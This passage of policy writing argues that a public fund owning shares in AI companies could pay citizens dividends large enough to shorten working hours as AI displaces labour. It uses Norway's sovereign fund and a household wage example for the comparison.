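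Norway's public fund is worth over $300,000 per person, and paying out 3% of it each year would give each person about $9,000. In the household model used earlier, a woman who earns $20 an hour and receives $9,000 a year would cut her week from 40 hours to about 36. To choose a 15-hour week, she would need to receive about $112,000 a year. At 3%, that would take a fund of $3.7 million per person, twelve times the size of Norway's. No government could build such a fund in today's economy, but a fund that owned shares in AI companies would grow as they grew.

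A dividend is therefore the only one of these policies that could provide more leisure as AI replaced more labour. A shorter legal week doesn't help someone without a job, and a right to part-time work is of no use if the work no longer pays. But a fund must own assets before it can pay a dividend. A government that starts now could buy shares gradually or accept them in place of taxes. If it waits until AI companies earn most of the country's income, the same shares will cost far more, and their owners will have more money to oppose the taxes needed to buy them.
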